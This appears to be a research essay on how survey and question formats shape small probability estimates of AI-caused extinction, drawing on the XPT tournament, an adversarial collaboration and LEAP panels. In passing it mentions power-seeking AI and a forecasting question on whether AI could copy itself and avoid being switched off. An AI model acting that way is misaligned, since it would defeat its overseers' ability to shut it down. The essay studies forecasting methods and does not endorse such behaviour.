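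Some respondents may have misunderstood the 1-in-X format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who made this mistake could have entered a huge X to express serious concern. Such errors are hard to spot afterwards because any X of 1 or more is a valid answer. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* asked for percentages, so it could at least exclude anyone who entered a number above 100.

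Averaging the two rounds would not solve the problem, because the result depends on the type of average. The arithmetic mean of 5% and 1 in 15 million is 2.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.006%. Surveys that ask for percentages can also produce different answers. In earlier research by Rethink Priorities, US respondents' most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but their median was about 15%, over seven times the XPT public's median.

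### Would experts and superforecasters change their answers too?

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that the format probably had less effect on the tournament's participants. Most of the experts had already formed views on these risks, and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities than educated members of the public do.

The tournament data partly support this for superforecasters. Although they answered in percentages, more than a tenth of them put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 in 5 million. They were clearly able to write very small numbers, although some of these answers were exactly 0. Nearly all the AI experts answered the same question with at least 1 in 1,000. They may have believed the chance was that high, or the percentage scale may have discouraged them from going lower.

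Participants also had earlier estimates to anchor on. The XPT's background material included expert estimates where these existed, and Karger recalls an expert who based forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%. Existential catastrophe includes extinction but is a broader category. A superforecaster objected that Ord's estimate was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

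Even if the format affects experts less than the public, the effect could still be large. One critic pointed out that the public's answers fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, so the experts' could fall by four and still have fallen less. That would turn their 3% into about 1 in 300,000. As of Karger's September 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters, and no published test seems to have followed. Its early work on more accurate formats used other participants.

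### Unpacking

Wording can also change an estimate by drawing attention to the ways an event could happen. In 1994 Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler reported an experiment in which students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, and these added up to 73%. Psychologists call this effect unpacking, and it also made the probabilities for Tetlock's scenarios about Canada add up to well over 1.

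For AI, the list might come from the XPT's teams, whose proposed routes to catastrophe included nanobots, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and novel technologies. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction from AI a 0.5% chance. If a form then asks about each route separately and accepts only whole percentages, she has to enter at least 1% for any route she won't rule out. Entering 1% for each of the five gives a total of 5%, ten times her original estimate. Rounding causes most of the increase, but she rounds up five times only because the question was unpacked into five routes.

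Later experiments found that listing examples can also lower people's estimates if the examples are untypical, as when a question about disease mentions only unusual causes of death. People might therefore give extinction from AI a lower probability if the question began with nanobots than if it didn't describe how extinction could happen.

The superforecasters' medians show no obvious sign of unpacking. The institute asked about total extinction risk separately, and the median for 2100 was 1%. The medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and non-human causes add up to only 0.47%. The comparison is rough, because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total, and the total also covers causes that the institute didn't list.

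Dividing an event into steps that must all happen tends to lower its estimated probability. Hadshar describes how the researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways by 2070. He gave four steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, each assuming that the earlier ones had happened, for a combined chance of about 14%. A forecaster who said 50% at every step would get 6%, and one who added two more steps at 50% would get 1.6%. Extra steps that are almost certain to follow from the others should get nearly 100%, but forecasters reluctant to go that high can reach a near-zero forecast just by adding steps.

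Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, call judgments coherent if they are consistent with the axioms of probability theory. Judgments fail this test if someone's probabilities for the parts of an event add up to more than their probability for the whole. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) describes a statistical method that adjusts a person's answers to make them coherent, which can also make them more accurate. But if someone gives 0.5% for the whole and a total of 5% for the parts, we can't tell from coherence alone which is closer to the truth.

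### Partition dependence

When a form lists several possible outcomes, people's answers tend to drift towards an equal share for each. This is called partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the form divides up the possibilities. In 2003 the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed that even the grammar of a question can have this effect. People gave a lower probability that the week's hottest day would be Sunday than that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week. The two statements mean the same thing, but the first suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, while the second suggests two (it will or it won't).

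In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the diagram had six specific categories, people gave "all other problems" about 8%. Another group saw the diagram with three of those categories removed. They should have given "all other problems" about 47% to cover the missing categories, but they gave it 14%. A list of AI risks that ends with "anything else" could likewise produce a near-zero estimate for dangers that its designers forgot.

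For an event that the form does list, the drift usually raises a very small probability. Suppose someone believes that an AI outcome has a 0.1% chance, and her answer moves a tenth of the way towards an equal share. The result depends on whether she averages the percentages or the log odds:

| Number of options | Equal share | Answer if she averages percentages | Answer if she averages log odds |
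|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.1% | 0.20% |
| 3 | 33% | 3.4% | 0.19% |
| 5 | 20% | 2.1% | 0.17% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.1% | 0.16% |

A slight pull towards giving each option an equal share of the probability could account for most of a 2% or 5% forecast if people average percentages, but it would only about double a forecast of 0.1% if they average log odds.

The layout of the form may also move a small probability. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), medical experts had to mark several probabilities on a single line from 0 to 1, and they seemed to favour attractively spaced marks. On a 10-centimetre line, 0.1% and 1% are less than a millimetre apart, so anyone who spreads out the marks for appearance will change the small probabilities most in relative terms.

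Partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly across the possible answers, could help explain why ESPAI's 2023 question with five outcomes produced a lower mean (9%) than its direct question about extinction or disempowerment (16%). An equal share is 20% with five outcomes but 50% with the direct question's two possible answers, so the direct question should raise small probabilities more. However, the many respondents who answered 0% evidently did not shift toward an equal share.

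The same pull may have affected LEAP's question about three scenarios for AI progress. The average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose the slow scenario, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Even that scenario described AI as a useful assistant, and a critic wanted a fourth option in which progress more or less stopped. Adding it would lower an equal share from 33% to 25%. The expected vote for rapid progress might then fall even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

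## Do small estimates of AI catastrophe reflect real beliefs?

If a new answer format could cut the public's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000, the estimates of experts and superforecasters may also depend more on the format than on what they believe. We can't observe beliefs directly, but we can check whether people keep their low estimates after a long debate, whether those estimates fit their other forecasts, and whether they match what people would do about the risk.

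### Two long debates

During the XPT, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes Karger's smaller follow-up project, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's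 fell from 25% to 20%.

How much the two sides converged depends on how we measure the gap:

| Gap between the medians | XPT, start | XPT, end | Collaboration, start | Collaboration, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Ratio | 12 | 7.9 | 250 | 167 |
| Log odds | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The XPT gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the ratio fell by only a third and the gap in log odds by less than a fifth. The change in percentage points mostly reflects the fall in the experts' median, which was the higher of the two. The superforecasters' median also fell, and if it had stayed at 0.5%, the ratio would have fallen to 6.

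Persuasion explains only part of the change in forecasts during the collaboration. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

Adversarial collaborations often end without either side persuading the other. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had taken part in such projects said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

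### Different views of the world

The two groups' forecasts were much closer on the question about the next 1,000 years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Besides extinction and a halving of the population, that question covered AI causing average life satisfaction to fall below 4 out of 10.

That question changed both the period and the outcomes. Another changed only the outcome, asking for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics said 1% and the concerned group said 32%, so their estimates differed by a factor of 32 instead of 167. The sceptics evidently thought AI was much more likely to kill most people than to kill nearly everyone, but the two groups still disagreed widely until the question covered later centuries and milder harms.

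The sceptics' answers are fairly consistent. They expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. If we spread the sceptics' 30% evenly over 1,000 years, about 2.3% falls before 2100, and that includes harms much milder than extinction. The 30% may be somewhat inflated, because the question listed several separate outcomes, and people tend to give an event a higher probability when it is broken into parts. Even so, we might expect an estimate of 0.12% from people who think the danger is mostly centuries away.

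Both groups thought powerful AI would probably come by 2100. The concerned group gave this an 88% chance and the sceptics 90%. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of large mammals, many of which died out after humans arrived.

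Little that happens by 2030 is likely to settle this. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid being switched off. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

A survey after the XPT asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. But the follow-up question asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause, and the XPT's medians for extinction from any cause were already 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. The comparison may therefore greatly overstate how much assuming AGI changed people's views, and so how big a crux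 AGI is.

More recent forecasts do show that the pace of AI matters. In LEAP's Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for experts:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
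|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2100, the risk is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. In the XPT, the experts' median for a catastrophe of this size was 5.6 times the superforecasters'. A disagreement about the speed of AI could explain most of that gap, but only if the superforecasters had been sure of slow progress and the experts sure of rapid progress.

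### Different habits with small numbers

Two people with the same opinion may also write down different numbers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the XPT's numbers could be too high or too low.

The sceptics in the collaboration had read the same material and argued with the same people, but their final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of 20,000. They seemed to disagree less when they explained their views in words. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance. Much of the spread may come from how each sceptic turns "very unlikely" into a number.

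Habit is a poor explanation for the gap between the groups, though. The difference between 2045 and 2450 involves no small probabilities. If superforecasters simply wrote lower numbers than experts for anything unlikely, the ratio between the groups' estimates should be about the same for every kind of catastrophe. But Rosenberg and colleagues report that the XPT's experts gave higher estimates for every extinction risk, and that the difference was much larger for AI.

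Superforecasters also do not give low probabilities to every harm from AI. In Wave 9, their median probability was 70% for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The experts' median was 62%. The superforecasters seem to believe that serious accidents are likely but that very few will grow into global catastrophes.

### Who took part

The ratio of 167 comes from 22 people chosen for their views. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited sceptics from XPT participants who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%. For the other group, it sought people it expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Because the groups were
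selected to be far apart, the ratio doesn't measure how much experts and superforecasters differ in general.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about what to conclude from the sceptics' steady estimates. One argued that a complicated argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records. A participant replied that the institute had picked these people because they disagreed. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics answered that people who start with low estimates can still raise them if a debate exposes flaws in their reasoning. The XPT gives this last point some support, since its organizers did not choose superforecasters for their views on AI, and the superforecasters' median estimate fell during the tournament.

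Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. In 2022, the XPT's AI experts gave a median probability of 12% that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. In 2026, the median among LEAP's experts was lower, even assuming rapid AI progress. Experts may have become less worried since 2022, but LEAP's panel also includes many economists and policy specialists, while the XPT recruited some of its experts from people who study existential risk.

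Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suspect that selection inflates nearly all such estimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone worried about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. Some superforecasters refused to join the XPT because the risks seemed unreal, but this shows only that some sceptics are missing. Selection of this kind makes the group's median a poor guide to what other informed people think, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate insincere.

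### Does a good record favour either side?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy on the XPT's 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don't show that the most accurate forecasters shared a view of long-run risk, which would have been a reason to trust that view.

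The data count against a strong relationship between skill and risk estimates, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant, and luck strongly affects a record of 38 questions. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15.

If we treat the four AI questions as independent and multiply the probabilities, the experts gave the actual results about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But these questions were about how fast AI would improve. The groups in the collaboration disagreed mainly about what would happen once AI was powerful, so a forecaster who is right about benchmark scores may still be wrong about extinction.

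Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. The XPT participants who worried most about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. These results fit the explanation, but the extreme long-range forecasts would also fit a sincere belief that the danger begins only when AI is far more capable than people.

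### The case against using these estimates

Even a sincere estimate may be useless. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar cases, as car insurers do; by using a reliable model, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones; or by appealing to their own judgement. Extinction from AI has no similar cases and no such model, so only judgement is left. These judgements differ enormously, with the middle half of the XPT's AI experts giving estimates from 0.25% to 12%. A government that restricts the release of AI models owes the people harmed by the restriction a reason they could accept, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think an expert's guess is good enough.

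They also argue that a track record can't show who is exaggerating small risks. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability, while another does the same but never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the two people forecast different events, each would need to make about 100 million forecasts before the log score could reliably show that the first was better. With the Brier score, each would need about a trillion.

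These numbers are so large partly because the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, luck would affect both in the same way, and comparing them by log score would take somewhat over 100,000 events, including a little over 1,000 with a true chance below 1%. That test is feasible for weather forecasts, but AI has far fewer than 1,000 resolved questions of this kind, so the practical conclusion still holds.

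Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) make a different objection in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. Some harms, such as deaths in pandemics, are fat-tailed: a few extreme cases account for most of the total. Forecasters in tournaments estimate the probability that a harm will exceed some threshold, but people managing a risk need to know how bad it could get beyond that point.

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) put this in a formula. Let K be the threshold and Pₓ the probability that the harm exceeds x. The expected harm from events above the threshold is

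K × P_K + ∫ Pₓ dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The first term is the probability times the harm at the threshold, and the second accounts for the harm beyond it. Suppose the probability of exceeding x falls in proportion to 1/x^α, where a smaller α means a fatter tail. For α above 1, the formula simplifies to K × P_K × α/(α − 1). If there is a 1% chance that a disaster will kill more than 10 million people, the first term is 100,000 expected deaths. The total is 150,000 if α is 3 but 1.1 million if α is 1.1. Two people could therefore both correctly put the chance at 1% and still disagree about the expected harm by a factor of about seven. If α is 1 or less, as Taleb and colleagues estimate for pandemics and wars, the formula gives an infinite result.

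This objection is weakest for extinction, because nothing worse can happen if we count only people alive today. It is much stronger for a question about whether more than 10% of humanity will die. The XPT superforecasters' 2.13% for that outcome gives 17 million expected deaths if each catastrophe kills exactly 10% of 8 billion people. Including their 0.38% for extinction raises this minimum to about 44 million. Asking about several thresholds therefore captures some of the information about death tolls that a single probability leaves out.

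Taleb and colleagues prefer extreme value theory, which estimates the shape of a distribution's tail from past extremes. There have been no AI catastrophes to estimate from, so the method can't replace judgement here.

### Replies from forecasters

Tetlock and colleagues answer that their tournaments avoided very unlikely events and that they never designed them to measure tails. They concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, though nobody knows how rare an event must be before they stop helping.

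Their own illustration shows that when real threats are rare, even skilled forecasters' alarms are nearly all false. With a typical superforecaster's skill, an alarm that catches half of all real threats also goes off in 16% of harmless cases. For ordinary forecasters, the figure is 31%. If only one case in 1,000 is a real threat, about one in 320 of the superforecasters' alarms is real, compared with about one in 620 for ordinary forecasters.

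The main reply is that governments rely on probabilities whether or not they write them down, because they have limited money and must judge how likely each threat is when choosing which to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, which makes sense only if an invasion is very unlikely. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a US president would have done differently in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask what anyone would do differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%. Each side has picked an example that suits it, since the first increase is tenfold and the second is small.

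Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that governments should also check whether those policies are good enough if the risk is high. *Big bang, low bar* argues that for extreme harms, the bar for taking a warning seriously should be low. That argument is a reason to investigate a risk, but it doesn't establish how much a government should spend.

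Another option is to report a range. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6, and its "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between them shows how much we don't know, which a single probability would hide. CSET thinks this approach suits AI, where ignorance is a bigger problem than randomness. But a government still has to decide what to do when a measure would be worthwhile at one end of the range and wasteful at the other.

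### When a tenfold error matters

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 800 million people and a government values each life at $1 million, for a total loss of $800 trillion. A safety measure would reduce the probability of the catastrophe by a hundredth of its value, for example from 1% to 0.99%. Its expected benefit is

probability × 0.01 × $800 trillion

This is $80 billion if the probability is 1% and $8 billion if it is 0.1%.

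| Cost of the measure | Probability at which it breaks even | Worth it at 1%? | Worth it at 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.0125% | Yes | Yes |
| $20 billion | 0.25% | Yes | No |
| $200 billion | 2.5% | No | No |

A tenfold error changes only the decision about the $20 billion measure, because its break-even point lies between the two estimates. The sceptic who wanted the same response to 1% and 25% would be right about the two cheaper measures but wrong about this one.

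The XPT's superforecasters gave small probabilities for AI catastrophe, but they evidently did not think the risk should be ignored. When the institute asked how participants would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, or assign 100 new researchers, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share. Their disagreement about the risk did not seem to affect these small decisions. The superforecasters put another risk first only in the survey after the tournament, when they gave nuclear risks the most out of $50 billion in an imaginary world with no existing spending.

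An error about the measure's effect would matter as much as an error about the risk. If the measure reduced the probability by a thousandth instead of a hundredth, every break-even point would be ten times as high. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, a higher estimate of the risk would be a stronger reason not to restrict it.

A forecaster may also already assume that governments will act. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because they had come to think a slowdown in AI research was more likely. A government that dropped its plans for a slowdown because of the 30% estimate would remove one of the reasons the estimate fell. To decide whether to adopt a measure, it would need two forecasts, one with the measure and one without.

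## Which question designs make small probabilities more accurate?

A government comparing forecasts with and without a safety measure may need to detect a change as small as from 1% to 0.99%. No known question format is that precise. Researchers and forecasters have proposed many ways to collect more accurate small probabilities, but they have tested few on probabilities below 1%, and hardly any on questions about AI.

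### Testing formats on events with known answers

Researchers can test question formats on rare events whose frequency is on record, such as deaths from lightning, even though nobody can check a forecast of extinction. They can ask different groups the same question in different formats and see which format gives the most accurate answers.

Pavel Atanasov, who works with the Forecasting Research Institute, led a large experiment of this kind. In September 2024 Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some formats were producing more accurate answers than others for unlikely events. He didn't say which, and he warned that the team had forecasts from only a few hundred people, so the result might not hold up. The institute doesn't seem to have published results since. Its forum posts up to November 2025 cover LEAP, language models and biosecurity, but not this experiment.

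Even a clear result for lightning deaths would leave open whether it applies to extinction from AI, which, unlike lightning deaths, has no past frequency. Karger hopes to connect the two with intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, when new technology may have changed the risk. Morris describes another plan to test top forecasters in simulated worlds, where the researchers can find out the true answer.

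Questions with known answers could also show whose small probabilities to trust. Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris, suggested recalculating the XPT's results with less weight, or none, for people who do badly on such questions.

### "1 in X" answers

A form that asks people to complete "1 in ___" makes tiny probabilities easy to enter. One in 30 million is simpler to type and check than 0.0000033%. The format doesn't work for likely events, because whole numbers can't express any probability between 1 in 2 and certainty. A survey that covers both likely and unlikely AI milestones would need a second format.

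Most research on "1 in X" concerns how people read probabilities, not how they state them. *The 1-in-X effect on the subjective assessment of medical probabilities* reports seven experiments in which people saw 1 in 200 as a bigger chance than 5 in 1,000, although the two are equal. Sirota and Juanchich (2019) found in *Ratio format shapes health decisions* that "1 in X" also made people's impressions less accurate. The effect is moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations across 11 comparisons with 1,131 people. Its cause is unclear. In Savadori and Pighin's (2025) experiments, reported in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, people found these ratios easier to picture but were no faster at recalling examples.

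Although the "1 in X" format may make a risk feel larger to people reading it, it may lower the probabilities people give as answers. If 1 in 200 feels larger than 0.5%, someone trying to express a certain level of worry should choose a larger X, which means a lower probability. The public's answers in the XPT survey did fall when the format changed, but a moderate effect on a rating scale can't plausibly explain a drop by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

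Pighin (2023) notes that the 1-in-X format is also hard to calculate with. Halving a risk means doubling X, and adding 1 in 300 to 1 in 700 gives 1 in 210. A form could do this arithmetic for respondents. If one types 1 in 2,000, the form could display "0.05%, or 5 in 10,000" and ask for confirmation. This should also catch respondents who think a larger X means a larger risk.

Two other alternatives to percentages have worked badly for rare events. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* describes a medical project in which doctors found it very hard to picture 100 patients with a particular set of characteristics, because cancer of the oesophagus is rare in the Netherlands. The researchers also tried lotteries, in which an expert compares a bet on the event to one with a known chance of winning. The doctors often found the situations hard to imagine, and the comparisons took too long for a project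 that needed thousands of probabilities.

### Logarithmic scales

An ordinary line from 0 to 100% has no room to mark the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%. In 2000 the physicians Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz and their colleagues introduced a "magnifier scale" for health risks. It is a line from 0 to 100% with a picture of a magnifying glass over the lowest 1%. Inside the glass the scale is logarithmic, so 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are evenly spaced.

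The magnifying glass gives people room to mark a small probability, but it is also a hint that the answer should be small. People who only mean "very unlikely" may also choose its lowest mark. In an experiment that compared five formats for judging known probabilities, numerical answers were generally more accurate than rating scales or a mark on an ordinary line. Asking for a number may therefore be better than asking for a mark, and a magnifier scale on a screen should at least display the number that each mark stands for.

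Logarithmic scales cause a different problem when people draw a curve to show how likely each value of a quantity is, such as the number of cases in an outbreak. Someone who draws the curve by eye may imply a forecast they didn't intend. For example, a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic axis might be centred on 1,000 cases, with a 5% chance of fewer than 100 and a 5% chance of more than 10,000. The curve looks symmetrical, but in ordinary numbers the range from 1,000 to 10,000 is ten times as wide as the range from 100 to 1,000. The average of the forecast is about 2,700 cases, while the single most likely value is about 140.

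*Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 1,275 forecasts that 442 people made on Metaculus in 2022. The forecasts answered six questions about mpox, some of which used logarithmic scales. Forecasts on those scales gave a lot of probability to very large outbreaks, perhaps more than people intended, the paper suggests. But they tended to score better, especially two and three weeks ahead, because most forecasters had underestimated the outbreak and the long upper tails happened to include the true numbers. In an outbreak that died out quickly, the same tails would have made the scores worse.

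The mpox forecasts also gave probability to outcomes that were practically impossible. One week before the deadline, the combined forecast put a 10% chance on Canada having fewer than 38 total cases, when Canada had already reported 260. McAndrew and colleagues suggest letting forecasters give some outcomes a probability of zero. The form could also exclude values below the current figure when a question asks about a running total that can't fall, or about the highest score any AI has achieved on a benchmark.

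A question can also name a probability, such as 1% or 0.1%, and ask for the value that matches it, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend in *Improving judgments of existential risk*. For example, an AI researcher might give the benchmark score that has only a 1% chance of being exceeded next year. Analysts then don't have to estimate the 1% point by extending a curve. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compared this format with ordinary probability questions, using data from 1,147 people who each completed five surveys. But it examined how well the formats measure forecasting skill. Checking whether people's 0.1% values are right would take thousands of resolved questions, by the rule of three.

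### Choosing the order of magnitude first

Pinsent also suggested asking for small probabilities in two steps. People first choose a range, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then pick a number within it. The first step makes them consider whether they mean 1% or 0.01%, which a percentage box does not. The first step is useful even if the second adds nothing, because someone who chooses the right range and is assigned its midpoint in log odds will be wrong by a factor of about three at most.

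The list of ranges could bias the answers. If it runs from "more than 1 in 10" to "less than 1 in a million", a person with no real opinion may choose something in the middle, around 1 in 3,000. If it stops at "less than 1 in 1,000", the same person may choose something around 1 in 100. Designers could instead ask whether the chance is above or below 1 in 1,000 and then move up or down depending on the answer, but the starting number might become an anchor. They could check for this by starting different people at different numbers.

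No one seems to have tested whether this method makes forecasts more accurate. Pinsent expects it to help because people rarely think about events as unlikely as one in 100 million, so they write 0.001% when 0.000001% would be closer to their view. He thinks the opposite mistake is much rarer. If he is right, the method should lower people's answers, but lower answers are more accurate only if the true probability is low.

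### Comparison with reference events

Karger demonstrated how reference events work by asking Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States will die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million, and he then told her that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The actual chance is about 1 in 50,000, so her error fell from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of about 1.4.

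Rodriguez used the lightning figure to think about stings rather than copying it, which is how the method should work. But this was one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether such information improves answers on average. The example also shows why a reference event must cover the same period as the question. A lifetime chance of 1 in 50,000 is about 1 in 4 million per year, so if she had been thinking of a single year, her first guess would have been right.

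*The Impact of Frequency Formats on the Measurement of Subjective Probability*, by Beuer-Krüssel and Krumpal, offers some evidence from surveys about deviant behaviour, where people tend to overestimate rare risks. Telling respondents how often such events happen, in a form like "5 in 1,000", reduced the bias in their later estimates. For AI milestones, the closest equivalent would be the past frequency of similar achievements, but people would have to agree on which achievements count as similar.

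Lightning may be a poor comparison for another reason. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2016) found that people give probabilities closer to 0 or 1 when they think an event is knowable in principle than when they think it is random. Lightning deaths seem random, but whether a certain kind of AI can prove a theorem may seem like something an expert could know. The same person might therefore use the probability scale differently for the two events.

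The reference events should lie on both sides of the likely answer, so that people who give a low number have to judge the forecast event less likely than one reference event and more likely than another. The XPT's survey of the public did not do this. Its least likely reference event had a probability of 1 in 10 million, but the median answers were 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, so at least half of the respondents had no reference event below their answer. Adding one at 1 in a billion would fix that, but might also pull answers down further.

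A survey designer can't know the likely answer in advance, but can choose each example based on the last reply. Someone who says the event is less likely than ten heads in a row (about 1 in 1,000) next sees a rarer example, and someone who says it is more likely sees a more common one. The designer can also give two random halves of the sample different lists of examples. If the halves' median estimates differ by a factor of 100, the estimates mostly reflect which list people saw.

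### Consistency checks

A form can check a person's answers for contradictions while they can still change them. For example, the chance of extinction can't be higher than the chance that a tenth of humanity dies, and the chance of an event by 2030 can't be higher than its chance by 2050. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give the example of someone who thinks a war in the next three years is less likely than a war in a particular one of those years. They consider such checks especially valuable for events with near-zero probabilities, where there are few outcomes to score and even careful people's answers can be erratic.

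Other answers are possible but suspicious. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance next year and a 1% chance by 2100 is implying that the danger almost disappears after next year. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, the cumulative risk would exceed 50% by 2100. Pinsent's version of the check shows forecasters in plain words what their answers imply. Someone who gives biological risks 1% and natural pandemics 0.8% would read that they attribute 80% of biological risk to natural pandemics, and could then correct either number.

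When two of a person's answers about small probabilities contradict each other, it is better to ask them about it than to adjust the answers statistically afterwards, because the adjustment doesn't show which answer they would give up.

These checks work on individuals' answers, not on group medians, and they can't detect answers that are consistent but wrong. For example, a respondent who enters one in a million for every date and every catastrophe will pass.

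### Splitting an event into conditional steps

Splitting an event into steps, as Carlsmith did for AI systems seeking power, lets people estimate larger probabilities, which most people have more practice with. For example, four steps at 30% each multiply to about 0.8%.

The main objection is that errors in the same direction multiply, which can make the result far too low. If the correct probability for each of those four steps was 40%, the combined probability should have been 2.6%, more than three times as high.

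People may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. The XPT's four AI questions show how much this matters. If the superforecasters' figures are read as chances of progress at least as fast as what occurred on each question, multiplying them gives about 1 in 32,000 for all four. The multiplication is wrong because the questions were correlated, so the first surprise should have sharply raised the chances of the others.

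A chain also describes only one route to the outcome. If a milestone can happen in a way that skips the second step, the forecaster has to add the probability of that route. But in some experiments, people who learned about a second unlikely way for something to happen judged it less likely overall, as though they had averaged the two chances. It is therefore safer to ask for the numbers separately and combine them by computer.

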